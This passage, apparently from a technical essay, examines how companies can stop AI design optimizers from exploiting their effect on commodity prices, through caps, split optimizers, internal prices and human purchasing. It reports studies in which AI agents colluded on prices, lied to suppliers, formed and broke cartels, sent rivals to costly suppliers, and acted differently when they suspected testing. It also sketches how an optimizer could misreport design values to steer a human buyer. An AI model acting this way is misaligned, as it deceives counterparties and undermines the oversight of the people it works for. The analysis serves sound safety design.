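A cap on copper is of little use if it covers only copper bought as metal, because pumps, cables and ready-made heat exchangers also contain copper, which their makers buy in the same market. Suppose the large buyer's optimizer has used up its cap of 150 units and then finds a design whose bought-in components contain another 50. The price rises from 115 to 120, which adds 750 to the cost of the 150 units, and the component makers will probably raise their prices too. Searching many designs is enough to produce this result, even if the optimizer has no aim of evading the cap, because some of the designs will contain uncounted copper.

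Rule 10b-18 has similar gaps, since its volume limit doesn't cover privately negotiated purchases, derivatives or purchases abroad. That may be acceptable for a rule that only defines when a company is safe from one kind of lawsuit, and other laws against manipulation still apply. But a design optimizer's cap has to cover all the copper in the finished product, including metal wasted in manufacturing. The company can get those figures from its suppliers' lists of materials, without knowing anything about the suppliers as people.

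A cap on one material also pushes the search towards others, whose markets may be much smaller. Suppose that an additive makes aluminium conduct heat better, and the world produces 50 tonnes of it a year. One gram in each of ten million cooling plates comes to 10 tonnes, a fifth of world output. The additive might be such a small part of each plate's cost that a spending limit would not catch it. Every material in the database therefore needs its own cap, calculated from world output before the search begins. The safest default for a material without a calculated cap is zero.

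The boundaries of a market can be hard to define. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale sold about €50 billion of stock-index futures that a rogue trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up. The bank said its sales never exceeded 8% of turnover on any one exchange and so had no serious effect on the market. Kyle and Obizhaeva treat Europe's stock and futures markets as a single market, in which the sales came to about 28% of a normal day's volume. On that basis, their model predicts a fall of 10.8%, close to the actual 9.4%.

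This doesn't prove that the bank caused the fall, because there was plenty of other bad news that month and a square-root model predicts a fall of only 0.6%. Their model also assumes that trading the same percentage of volume has a larger effect in a busier market, which contradicts the square-root law. They concede that a square root fits individual stocks somewhat better, though a straight line fits slightly better for the largest orders in the most active stocks. But the problem of boundaries doesn't depend on their model. Several grades of copper may come from the same refineries, and a company that stays below 1% of each grade's output can still take far more than 1% of the one grade in short supply if the refineries divert metal to fill its orders.

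Other people's purchases are the hardest to count. In the 1980s many American funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling stock futures automatically as prices fell. In July 1987 one of its leading proponents, Hayne Leland, told Congress that these trades would average less than 2% of all trading in stocks and derivatives, and might reach 3 to 4% after a major one-day fall. That October, portfolio insurers sold about two thirds of a normal day's volume over roughly four days, or about 17% a day, while stock prices fell 32%. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's model, the insurers' selling accounts for about half of that fall. Each fund could have stayed within a modest cap and the total would still have been enormous, because they all followed much the same rule.

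A successful design could have the same effect. If thirty companies copy a cooling system and each needs 1% of the world's output of an alloy, together they need 30%, and the price in everyone's table is wrong. The SEC adds together the purchases of a company and its affiliates, which makes it harder to evade the cap by using many buyers, but competing companies are not affiliates. A firm that supplies the same optimizer to all thirty could set a joint cap. A single company can at least calculate what would happen if its design became standard. If it owns 3% of the world's data centres and its design would use 1% of the alloy's global output, adoption by every data centre would use about a third, and the company should expect to pay more for the alloy well before that.

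## Splitting decisions among small optimizers

A scale cap limits how much an optimizer may buy. A company can instead leave total purchases uncapped and divide the design work among many optimizers, each so small that a market model would hardly improve its score. For example, each one might design the cooling for a single data centre. It gets a price table, searches for the best design and orders its own copper.

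Splitting decisions among small optimizers imitates a market with many small buyers, none of whom buys enough to gain much by considering how their purchases affect the price. Unlike the buyers in such a market, the optimizers all belong to one company, which would be better off if they acted together.

### Ten optimizers in place of one

Suppose the large copper buyer divides its cooling systems equally among N optimizers. Each has only 1/N of the places to put copper, so the marginal value of copper falls N times as fast for each optimizer as for the whole company. The price still depends on the total order, Q.

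Suppose also that each optimizer has the supply curve but allows only for its own effect on the price. It then buys until its marginal value equals the price plus the amount that its last unit adds to the cost of its other units. Since the optimizers are identical, each buys Q/N, and the condition is

160 − 0.2Q = 100 + 0.1Q + 0.1Q/N,

which gives

Q = 60/(0.2 + 0.1(1 + 1/N)).

| Optimizers | Total units | Price | Joint gain |
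|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 115 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 171 | 117.1 | 4,408 |
| 10 | 194 | 119.4 | 4,121 |
| 100 | 199 | 119.9 | 4,013 |
| No limit | 200 | 120 | 4,000 |

With enough optimizers, the company reaches the same outcome as a single settled price taker. It gives up at most 500, the value of its buyer power. Its purchases still move the price as a large buyer's do, and they raise it further, from 100 to almost 120 instead of 115.

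Splitting decisions among small optimizers does shrink the incentive to model the market. Suppose ten optimizers treat the settled price of 120 as fixed, so each orders 20 units and gains 400. If one of them receives the supply curve, it cuts its order to 19.1 units and gains another 0.9, which is too little to justify building a market model. But if all ten cut their orders to 15 units, each gains 450 instead of 400. A small optimizer therefore benefits much more from coordinating with the other nine than from modeling the copper market.

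Self-interest makes that hard. If all ten are holding back at 15 units, any one can raise its own gain from 450 to 491 by ordering 21, which lowers each of the others' gains by about 9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it favours safety, as long as each optimizer's score covers only its own part.

Splitting doesn't make repeated searching more stable. Each of the ten optimizers has an r of only 0.05, but if they all respond to the last price at once, their total orders swing just as the single large buyer's did. In a company twice the size, each optimizer would have an r of only 0.1, but the joint r would be 1, so the orders would never settle.

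Hardt and colleagues prove a matching result, Corollary 3, about performative power, their measure of how far a firm can change the people it deals with. If C firms have the same objective and each person picks one at random, each firm has 1/C of a monopoly's power. As C grows, the firms' choices approach a performatively stable point, a choice that looks best on the data it produces. The settled order of 200 units at a price of 120 is such a point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the choice. An optimizer given only the price of 120 has no evidence that a total of 150 units would be better.

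If all C firms in the corollary collude, their power adds up to a monopoly's, and they would choose the performatively optimal point, which is 150 units in the copper example. Hardt and colleagues give common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in many competitors, as one reason for such collusion. This reason could also apply to the parts of a split optimizer, since they have a common owner from the start.

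### How the parts recombine

Scoring each optimizer on the company's total profit would make the market model valuable again, even though total profit is what the company cares about. Each part would count the effect of its order on every part's bill, and the total order would be 150 units however many parts there were. If the other nine parts ordered 20 units each, a part scored on total profit would use the supply curve to cut its own order to 10.9 units, which would raise the company's gain by 91. That is a hundred times the gain from the same model when a part is scored on its own profit. With N parts the ratio is N squared, so keeping the scores separate matters more as the company splits the work more finely.

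Identical copies can also act together without a shared score. Ten copies of one program with the same data will place the same order. A copy that reasons from this fact compares ten orders of 20 with ten orders of 15 and picks 15, rather than considering what happens if it alone orders less. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s, and decision theorists still disagree about it because one copy's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. A simple search program won't reason this way, since the other copies appear in its calculation only as a price. A general-purpose language model might, because its training data includes the argument.

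The law won't keep the parts of a company separate either. In the 1984 Copperweld case, the US Supreme Court held that coordination between a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary does not count as a conspiracy under the main American law against cartels. If a company's optimizers learn to hold back together, they break no agreement and their owner makes more money, so only the suppliers and whoever is responsible for safety have a reason to object.

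### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Software can learn this kind of restraint by itself. Most of the evidence is about sellers keeping prices up, the mirror image of buyers keeping them down, and none of it comes from design optimizers.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In the basic version, two sellers each chose among 15 prices and could remember only the previous round's prices. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, which normally ran until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

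On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopoly's, two sellers reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. To find out why neither of the two sellers undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost the first seller money overall. Sellers with no memory could not punish price cuts, and they priced almost competitively.

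At a middling setting, the learning took 850,000 rounds on average, or about 70,000 years for a company that buys copper once a month. This slowness is a weaker objection if the training takes place in a simulator, and it doesn't apply to language models, which need no such training.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, did not mention collusion, and gave the agents no way to exchange messages. They tested two versions of the instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The agents charged less with the version that mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales, and came close to monopoly profits with the version that repeated the importance of profit instead.

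The agents seldom mentioned price wars in their notes to themselves (239 of 88,419 sentences), but when they did, it was nearly always about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices. In February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2. The agents still priced above the competitive level, with an average price of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

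The same paper also reports a smaller experiment with buyers, which is closer to the copper problem. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, v, to both of them, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push the bids up to v and leave no profit. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 0.115v each, while those whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often kept 0.006v. If both had bid almost nothing, they would have made about 0.5v each, so the first pair made roughly a quarter of that. An engineer might add either instruction without realizing that it affects how strongly the buyers compete.

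*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes the closest case to the copper buyer's restraint. Its Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth, and each earns more if all of them trade cautiously, because large orders push the price towards the true value. When little random trading disturbed the price, the traders got about 75% of the way from competitive profits to those of a perfect cartel, though this raised their profits by only about 10%. They achieved this by responding to the price. After a large movement, which suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a round or two. When the traders could not observe the previous price, the extra profit fell to zero.

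When there was a lot of random trading, the traders still avoided large orders, but for a different reason. A large order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck. The program then gave large orders a very low estimated value and rarely tried them again, so the estimate was never corrected, even though large orders were profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Hiding past prices would not prevent it, but this behaviour doesn't involve modelling anyone, so it matters less for safety than for the price that suppliers receive.

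Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these traders have none. This is a fair point about the word and about who deserves blame, but it doesn't matter for a split optimizer, because splitting is meant to stop the parts from exploiting their joint effect on the price, whether or not they agree to do so.

Simulations with sellers that choose quantities instead of prices have had similar results. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes early work in which simple adaptive rules drifted towards near-monopoly quantities. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that could sell several goods divided the markets between them. Buyers would be doing the equivalent if one optimizer took copper and another aluminium, so that neither raised the price the other pays.

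### Making collusion harder

Later work suggests that collusion among language models is easier to break than these results imply. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights, and varied the number of sellers and how much they differed.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
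| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |

Adding agents helps keep prices down, although not steadily, since three agents raised prices more than two did. Five agents is also few compared with the dozens or hundreds of optimizers a large company might use. But these agents were independent sellers with separate profits, while a company's optimizers may be copies of one program. Using models of different sizes did not help, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did help, keeping prices within 2 to 8% of the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues relate this to Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations,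 in which pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

Short-sightedness is the most useful of these properties for a design optimizer, which doesn't need to consider the future to choose a cooling plate. But it has to be built into the score. When Fish and colleagues only told their agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often. An optimizer that is scored on a single order and then restarted with no memory has no later round in which to punish or reward anyone.

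*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that programs which learn only from the actions they take can sustain prices close to a monopoly's, whereas programs price competitively if they also work out what their other options would have earned. A design optimizer with a price table belongs to the second group because it calculates the cost of every design it considers without buying any.

Forbidding the optimizers to exchange messages would achieve much less. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that learning programs inevitably exchange information through the market, so a ban on open communication would not block the main channel. In the copper example, that channel is the price, and the company can close most of it by sending each optimizer one settled price and no history of earlier prices or orders.

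### Coordinating with internal prices

A company can keep information about the market from its optimizers and still gain the 500 that comes from buying less if it charges them an internal price that differs from the market price.

George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a systematic way to find such prices in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (1960). Their method suits a large problem made of nearly separate parts linked by a few shared limits. A coordinator sets a price for each shared resource, and each part's solver returns its best plan at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best combination of all the plans received so far that respects the limits, works out how much one more unit of each resource would be worth, and uses those values as the next prices. The process stops when no solver can find a plan that improves the total.

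Suppose that the company may use 150 units of copper and has ten optimizers. The coordinator first announces a price of 100, and each optimizer replies with a design that uses 30 units and is worth 3,900. There is enough copper for five of these designs, worth 19,500 in total. Another 30 units would allow a sixth, so one more unit is worth 3,900/30, or 130. The coordinator announces 130, and each optimizer now replies with a design that uses 15 units and is worth 2,175. All ten fit within the limit and together they are worth 21,750. At a price of 130 nobody can offer anything better, so the search is over. (Real problems take many more rounds. In linear problems a part may also find several plans equally good at the final prices, and the coordinator then has to tell it which to use.)

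The company buys the 150 units at the market price of 115 and gains the full 4,500. The internal price is 15 above the market price, which is the amount one more unit would add to the cost of the other 150. Every optimizer acts as a price taker, but the company as a whole uses all its buyer power.

The market knowledge has moved to the coordinator. Either someone had to know the supply curve to set the limit at 150, or the coordinator needs the curve to work out that the internal price should be 130. This can still be an improvement, because the coordinator receives only a few totals and never a design. It can therefore be a short program that people can read, while the powerful search happens in optimizers that receive only prices. But if the company uses a capable AI system as the coordinator and scores it on total profit, that system has every incentive the large buyer originally had,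 including the incentive to bluff.

The internal price also creates a small market of its own. An optimizer that asked for 13.6 units instead of 15 would lower the internal price slightly and gain about 1%, whereas modelling the copper market would have earned it only about 0.2%. To do this, it would need to model nine other programs, which is less worrying than modelling suppliers but still another reason not to let the optimizers see how the internal price responds to their requests.

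### Lange's rule and Hayek's objection

Economists argued about almost the same arrangement in the 1930s. Critics of socialism held that a planned economy could not use its resources sensibly because it had no real markets to set prices. Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them in a shortage and lowering them in a surplus. Managers of state firms would have to treat these prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production and expand until the cost of one more unit equalled its price.

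Lange saw that the managers of whole industries would influence prices. In a competitive market, he wrote, people take prices as given because there are too many of them for any one to make a difference. Under socialism, the board would have to impose the same behaviour as an accounting rule, so Lange relied entirely on managers deciding as if they could not move prices. Splitting a company's design work tries to create buyers that actually cannot move prices, and the prisoner's dilemma among the parts maintains that condition.

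In *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"* (1940), Friedrich Hayek asked how anyone would enforce such a rule. He argued that the board could not tell whether a manager was producing at the lowest possible cost, because competition is what reveals that cost. To check properly, the board would have to investigate whether anyone could have done better, which amounts to redoing the manager's job. Hayek expected managers to waste resources unnoticed more than he expected them to defy the rule and collect monopoly profits.

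The objection is weaker against software. A company can read an optimizer's score and see that the price enters it as a fixed number, and it can rerun the search as often as it likes. It can also test for price-taking by giving an optimizer the same price table twice, telling it first that it buys for a single data centre and then that it is one of a thousand copies. A price taker would place the same order both times. This test seems never to have been tried on a design optimizer, and a system that recognised it could act as a price taker only while being tested.

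Hayek's point applies more strongly when the optimizer is a general-purpose agent that writes its own plans. Such an agent can use a little less copper and give a sound engineering reason for it, and an auditor would have to redo the design to find out whether the price was the real reason. The easiest audit is probably to add up all the optimizers' orders and compare the total with what price takers would have bought. If ten optimizers keep ordering 150 units in total when price takers would order 200, they have learned to hold back.

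### What a split company gives up

The 500 in lost buyer power may be the smallest cost of splitting. A large customer can often negotiate a discount that ten small ones cannot get. With 5 off the starting price, the single buyer's best gain was about 5,280. Ten price-taking optimizers without the discount gain 4,000, so splitting loses the company about 1,280, or nearly a quarter of the single buyer's gain.

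Splitting also loses the savings from making many copies of one design. Suppose each new cooling plate design needs tooling that costs 200. Setting up ten separate designs, instead of one for all the data centres, then costs 2,000, which is half of the 4,000 the company hoped to gain. The company can tell the optimizers to share one plate, but then a single search has to choose the plate for everybody, and that search is large again.

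A different drawback of splitting by component is that it can miss improvements that require changing two components together. For example, a stronger pump might allow every plate to use half as much copper. But if separate optimizers design the pump and the plates, and each treats the other's current design as fixed, neither gains by changing first, because a stronger pump alone only adds expense and the current pump is too weak for thinner plates. Internal prices can help if the coordinator also puts a price on pumping power, but the coordinator has to know in advance which quantities the components share.

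The company can recover some of these losses by splitting only the decisions. Ten optimizers choose their designs, and one purchasing office combines the orders and negotiates the discount. This works as long as the office doesn't pass its knowledge of the suppliers back to the optimizers.

Suppliers have good reason to work out which orders come from the same buyer. Suppose ten optimizers approach a dealer under different names and each obtains a firm quote for 20 units. A dealer who believes the orders are unrelated will quote 102 per unit. The company then pays 20,400 for copper worth 28,000 and gains 7,600, far more than the 4,500 that buyer power could earn it. It makes this profit by deceiving the dealer, who has to buy the 200 units at 120 each and loses 3,600.

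A dealer who has lost money like this will start asking who the copper is for. Memory-chip makers already do something similar. In February 2026 TrendForce, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung were examining orders closely and asking buyers to disclose their end customers and volumes, to prevent hoarding and overbooking. Once a seller can add up the orders, it will quote each optimizer the price for the whole company's purchase, about 120. The optimizers' tables should have contained that price from the start, so a company that splits its design work honestly loses little by telling its suppliers the total before they ask.

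## Purchasing through humans

In human procurement, people deal with the sellers and commit the money while the optimizer works on the design. If the company tells its suppliers the total before they ask, people do that too. The copper order can still raise the price as much as before, but now people have to foresee the increase. How much this achieves depends on which decisions people make.

### Approving, negotiating or choosing

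People do least when the optimizer picks a design, a supplier and a quantity, and a person only accepts or rejects the order. The optimizer still needs a market model, because it has to work out what 150 units will cost before it can propose buying them.

Alternatively, the optimizer can finish the design from a price table and give a fixed parts list to people who negotiate the purchase. The optimizer then doesn't need a model of the market, but the negotiators can't change the quantity. If the table gives the old copper price of 100, the list includes 300 units, and the company pays 130 for each and gains nothing. If the table gives the settled price of 120, the list includes 200 units and the company gains 4,000.

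Good negotiators might get 5 off the starting price, which would raise that gain to 5,000. But they bargain from a weak position because they can't threaten to buy less. A sole supplier who knew that the 200 units were worth 28,000 could charge 140 each and leave the company with no gain.

People decide most when the optimizer gives them a menu of designs, each the best it can find for a certain amount of copper. For several values of C, it solves

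maximize V(x), subject to q(x) ≤ C,

which contains no copper price at all. A person finds out what the copper would cost and picks a design.

| What people do | Who predicts the market | Who sets the quantity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve orders | Optimizer | Optimizer | 4,500 with an accurate market model |
| Negotiate for a parts list | People | Optimizer | 4,000 at the settled price |
| Choose from a menu | People | People | 4,500 |

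### Working through the menu

In the copper example, the optimizer reports designs worth 7,750 with 50 units of copper, 15,000 with 100, 21,750 with 150 and 28,000 with 200. A buyer who knows the supply curve expects these quantities to cost 5,250, 11,000, 17,250 and 24,000 respectively, so the 150-unit design has the highest value net of copper cost, 4,500. A quote schedule gives the same result by giving the optimizer the sellers' prices, but sellers may refuse to offer one, whereas the menu of designs needs no commitment from them.

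It also helps in negotiations. If the sole supplier asks 140 a unit, the buyer can switch to the 100-unit design and still gain 1,000, while the supplier loses half its sale.

The menu earns 500 more than settled price taking, so it is worthwhile if delay and staff cost less than that. If each day without the new cooling system costs the company 1% of its gain, or 45, eleven days of negotiation would use up nearly all of the advantage, even before staff costs. For a buyer one tenth the size, the advantage is less than 2, which is too little to cover any negotiation. For a buyer twice the size, it is 1,500. Human purchasing therefore makes most sense for companies whose orders move prices, which are also the ones whose optimizers would otherwise have the most use for a market model.

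The buyer has to be good at the job, because misjudging the slope of the supply curve by a factor of two loses the whole advantage of 500, just as it does when an optimizer uses its own market model.

With many materials, the menu becomes impractically long, as a quote schedule does. The buyer could instead set a price for each material that includes the cost of pushing the market up. For copper that price is 130, and the optimizer then chooses 150 units by itself. The buyer is doing the coordinator's job from the split company, and this approach takes one number for each material instead of a design for every combination. The buyer must revise the prices if the quantities differ from what they assumed.

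### What the buyer's answer gives away

The optimizer may also receive information after the decision. A corrected copper price is useful for the next search, and the optimizer can learn little about anyone from it, at least until it has enough prices and orders to fit a supply curve.

The buyer's choice reveals roughly how much each unit raises the price. The buyer took 150 units instead of 100, so the extra 50 must have cost less than the 6,750 in value they added. The buyer also turned down the 200-unit design, so another 50 would have cost more than the 6,250 in value they would have added. Anyone who knows the starting price of 100 and assumes a straight supply curve can work out from this one decision that each unit raises the price by between 0.07 and 0.14 (the true figure is 0.1).

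A buyer may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the copper market. They might never pick the largest option, or might need the finance director's approval to spend more than 20,000. An optimizer that receives refusals therefore gets data on the buyer's habits mixed with data on the market, and either may help it predict the next decision.

Written reasons are the most revealing. A remark such as "Finance is nervous this quarter" or "the second supplier owes us a favour" describes particular people, and a language model can use it immediately. The company can translate the reason into an engineering limit before passing it on. To redesign a cooling plate, the optimizer only needs to be told "Use no more than 150 units". It doesn't need an answer once the company has accepted a design.

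### A reason to model the purchaser

The main objection to human purchasing is that the optimizer may model the buyer instead of the market. If its score counts only designs that people accept, predicting the buyer raises the score, just as predicting suppliers did. Modeling the buyer could be worse than modeling the market, because knowing how the buyer decides directly helps the optimizer fool the buyer. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits applies fully here, though it applied only loosely to suppliers.

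The menu also lets the optimizer change what the company buys with a small misreport. Suppose its score is the value of whichever design the company buys, without subtracting the cost. The 200-unit design then scores highest, although it earns the company 500 less than the 150-unit one. If the optimizer reports the 200-unit design's value as 28,600 instead of 28,000, an honest buyer will choose it. An engineer could easily attribute this error of about 2% to the simulation. Leaving the 150-unit design off the menu would also work half the time, because the buyer would then see equal gains from 100 and 200 units. If training rewards acceptance, it can favour such reports even if nobody intended it.

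One remedy is to score every design before the buyer sees it. A separate simulation calculates each design's value at its stated quantity, and the score is final whether or not anybody buys. The optimizer then can't raise its score by influencing the buyer, for the same reason that Drexler's adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. The company can also require the menu in a fixed format of numbers and drawings, so that there is no sales pitch to optimize. It can have one group of people check the engineering and another buy the copper.

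These measures have limits. Because a simulation scores the designs, the search can still exploit the simulation's mistakes, even though it can't exploit the buyer's. A score that ignores buyers' decisions also misses some of what buyers know, such as which plates are miserable to repair. And developers who keep the optimizer versions whose designs sell end up selecting for buyer acceptance again.

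A general-purpose model may also have habits from earlier training. Some models already behave differently when they have reason to think someone is judging them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested whether a design optimizer would learn to model its purchaser, or whether scoring designs first would prevent it.

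### How carefully people check

A buyer may not look closely even when nobody is trying to influence them. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should have checked it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

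Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

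Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they approved most of them even when fresh. Automation bias may explain much of the rest. Testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than a buyer spending an employer's money. The results also call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing manual approval in its own product.

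However, its records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen which method to use, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

People paid more attention to larger decisions. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Some may have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because they had caught a mistake. Still, the difference suggests that a buyer is more likely to think about one menu with four designs than about the two-hundredth purchase order of the month.

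The experiment is evidence for using software to check purchase orders. A simple program can compare every order with a scale cap, a price limit and a list of permitted suppliers, and it will apply them as strictly to the last order as to the first. But it can't check whether the optimizer obtained a good price honestly.

### Agents that buy for themselves

Giving the whole job to an AI agent would save staff costs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and Anthropic later admitted that its employees had goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The technology news site The Decoder reported that newer models made the shop profitable in a second phase, although people could still manipulate them. More recent agents have created a different problem by deceiving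 the people they deal with.

Andon Labs, the safety-testing company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a similar business in which a model starts with $500 and manages one vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers on the internet and orders by email. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, and even the honest ones try to get the most out of a customer. Under the model's instructions, only its final bank balance counts, so its objective is close to that of an optimizer maximizing value minus cost in a market that it can influence by writing to people.

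The price-fixing results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) come mainly from a version of the benchmark called the arena, in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers? | Fixed prices with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
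| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No, rejected the idea about 30 times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get its supplier down to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which was 26% lower than the real one. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's charges. A person approving the orders would have seen only soda at a good price, because the deception was in the emails.

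It isn't clear that lying increases earnings overall. The most successful model in the table didn't lie, while Opus 5.5 lied and finished last. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Comparisons between models can't settle the question, because the models differ in ability as well as honesty. Still, the soda example shows that a single false quote can be worth more than most of the savings from anticipating prices in the electricity studies.

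A model's name is also a poor guide to how it will behave. GPT-6 Sol lied where GPT-6 Astra had not, and Opus 5.5 refused to join the kind of cartel that Opus 5 had joined every time. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American law but later moved towards it.

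Cartel members did not reliably keep their agreements. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells an episode in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 a bottle and then charged $2.14. The models also interfered with each other's buying. Futurism reported that an earlier Claude model had deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers.

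By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was leading with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It recognised the test, recalled the paper describing it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, so it was still reasoning about people, in this case those who wrote the test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought that its caution explained only part of the poor result.

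Simulated profits don't guarantee real ones, either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them with real money. An early tally listed 15 businesses, all losing money, with 12 sales between them. Their obvious difficulty was selling, so the tally is weak evidence of how well the models bought.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measured bargaining more directly by having 18 models run a simulated online business for a year. None of them got a supplier down to its lowest acceptable price. On a scale where accepting the opening quote scores 0.50, they scored between 0.60 and 0.81. They were very reluctant to walk away. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The choice of model affected the score about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style did. Sixteen of the 18 models got no better price when they returned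 to the same supplier for the same item. These agents therefore seem to have gained little from knowing a particular supplier, although better agents might.

### Chatbots that negotiate for companies

Companies have used narrower software for several years. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring people to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained, according to Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart instead used a chatbot made by the company Pactum.

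The pilot covered vehicle fleet services and goods such as shopping carts. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, took 11 days on average and saved 1.5%, according to the conference organiser ProcureCon Supply Chain, which cites the *Harvard Business Review*. After Walmart expanded the programme, the agreement rate was 68% and the average saving 3%, according to ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*. The chatbot was conducting 2,000 negotiations at once, within exact limits on what it could concede. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that it closed deals in days instead of weeks, and that about three quarters of suppliers preferred it to a human.

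A 3% saving on the copper buyer's bill of 17,250 would be about 520, slightly more than the supply curve was worth. But Walmart's chatbot mostly replaced standard terms that nobody had negotiated, so its savings don't show that it bargains better than a person. Pactum reports that Honeywell has used Pactum's software for more than 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%, but this isn't a comparison with human buyers either.

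People still make the final decision on large or important contracts. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that software at the shipping company Maersk obtained better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but a human expert approved the final agreement. Strategic suppliers and major contracts require human judgment, according to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026). A copper order large enough to move the market presumably does too, so the best evidence for automated negotiation comes from purchases where a design optimizer would hardly need a market model.

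### When prices change within hours

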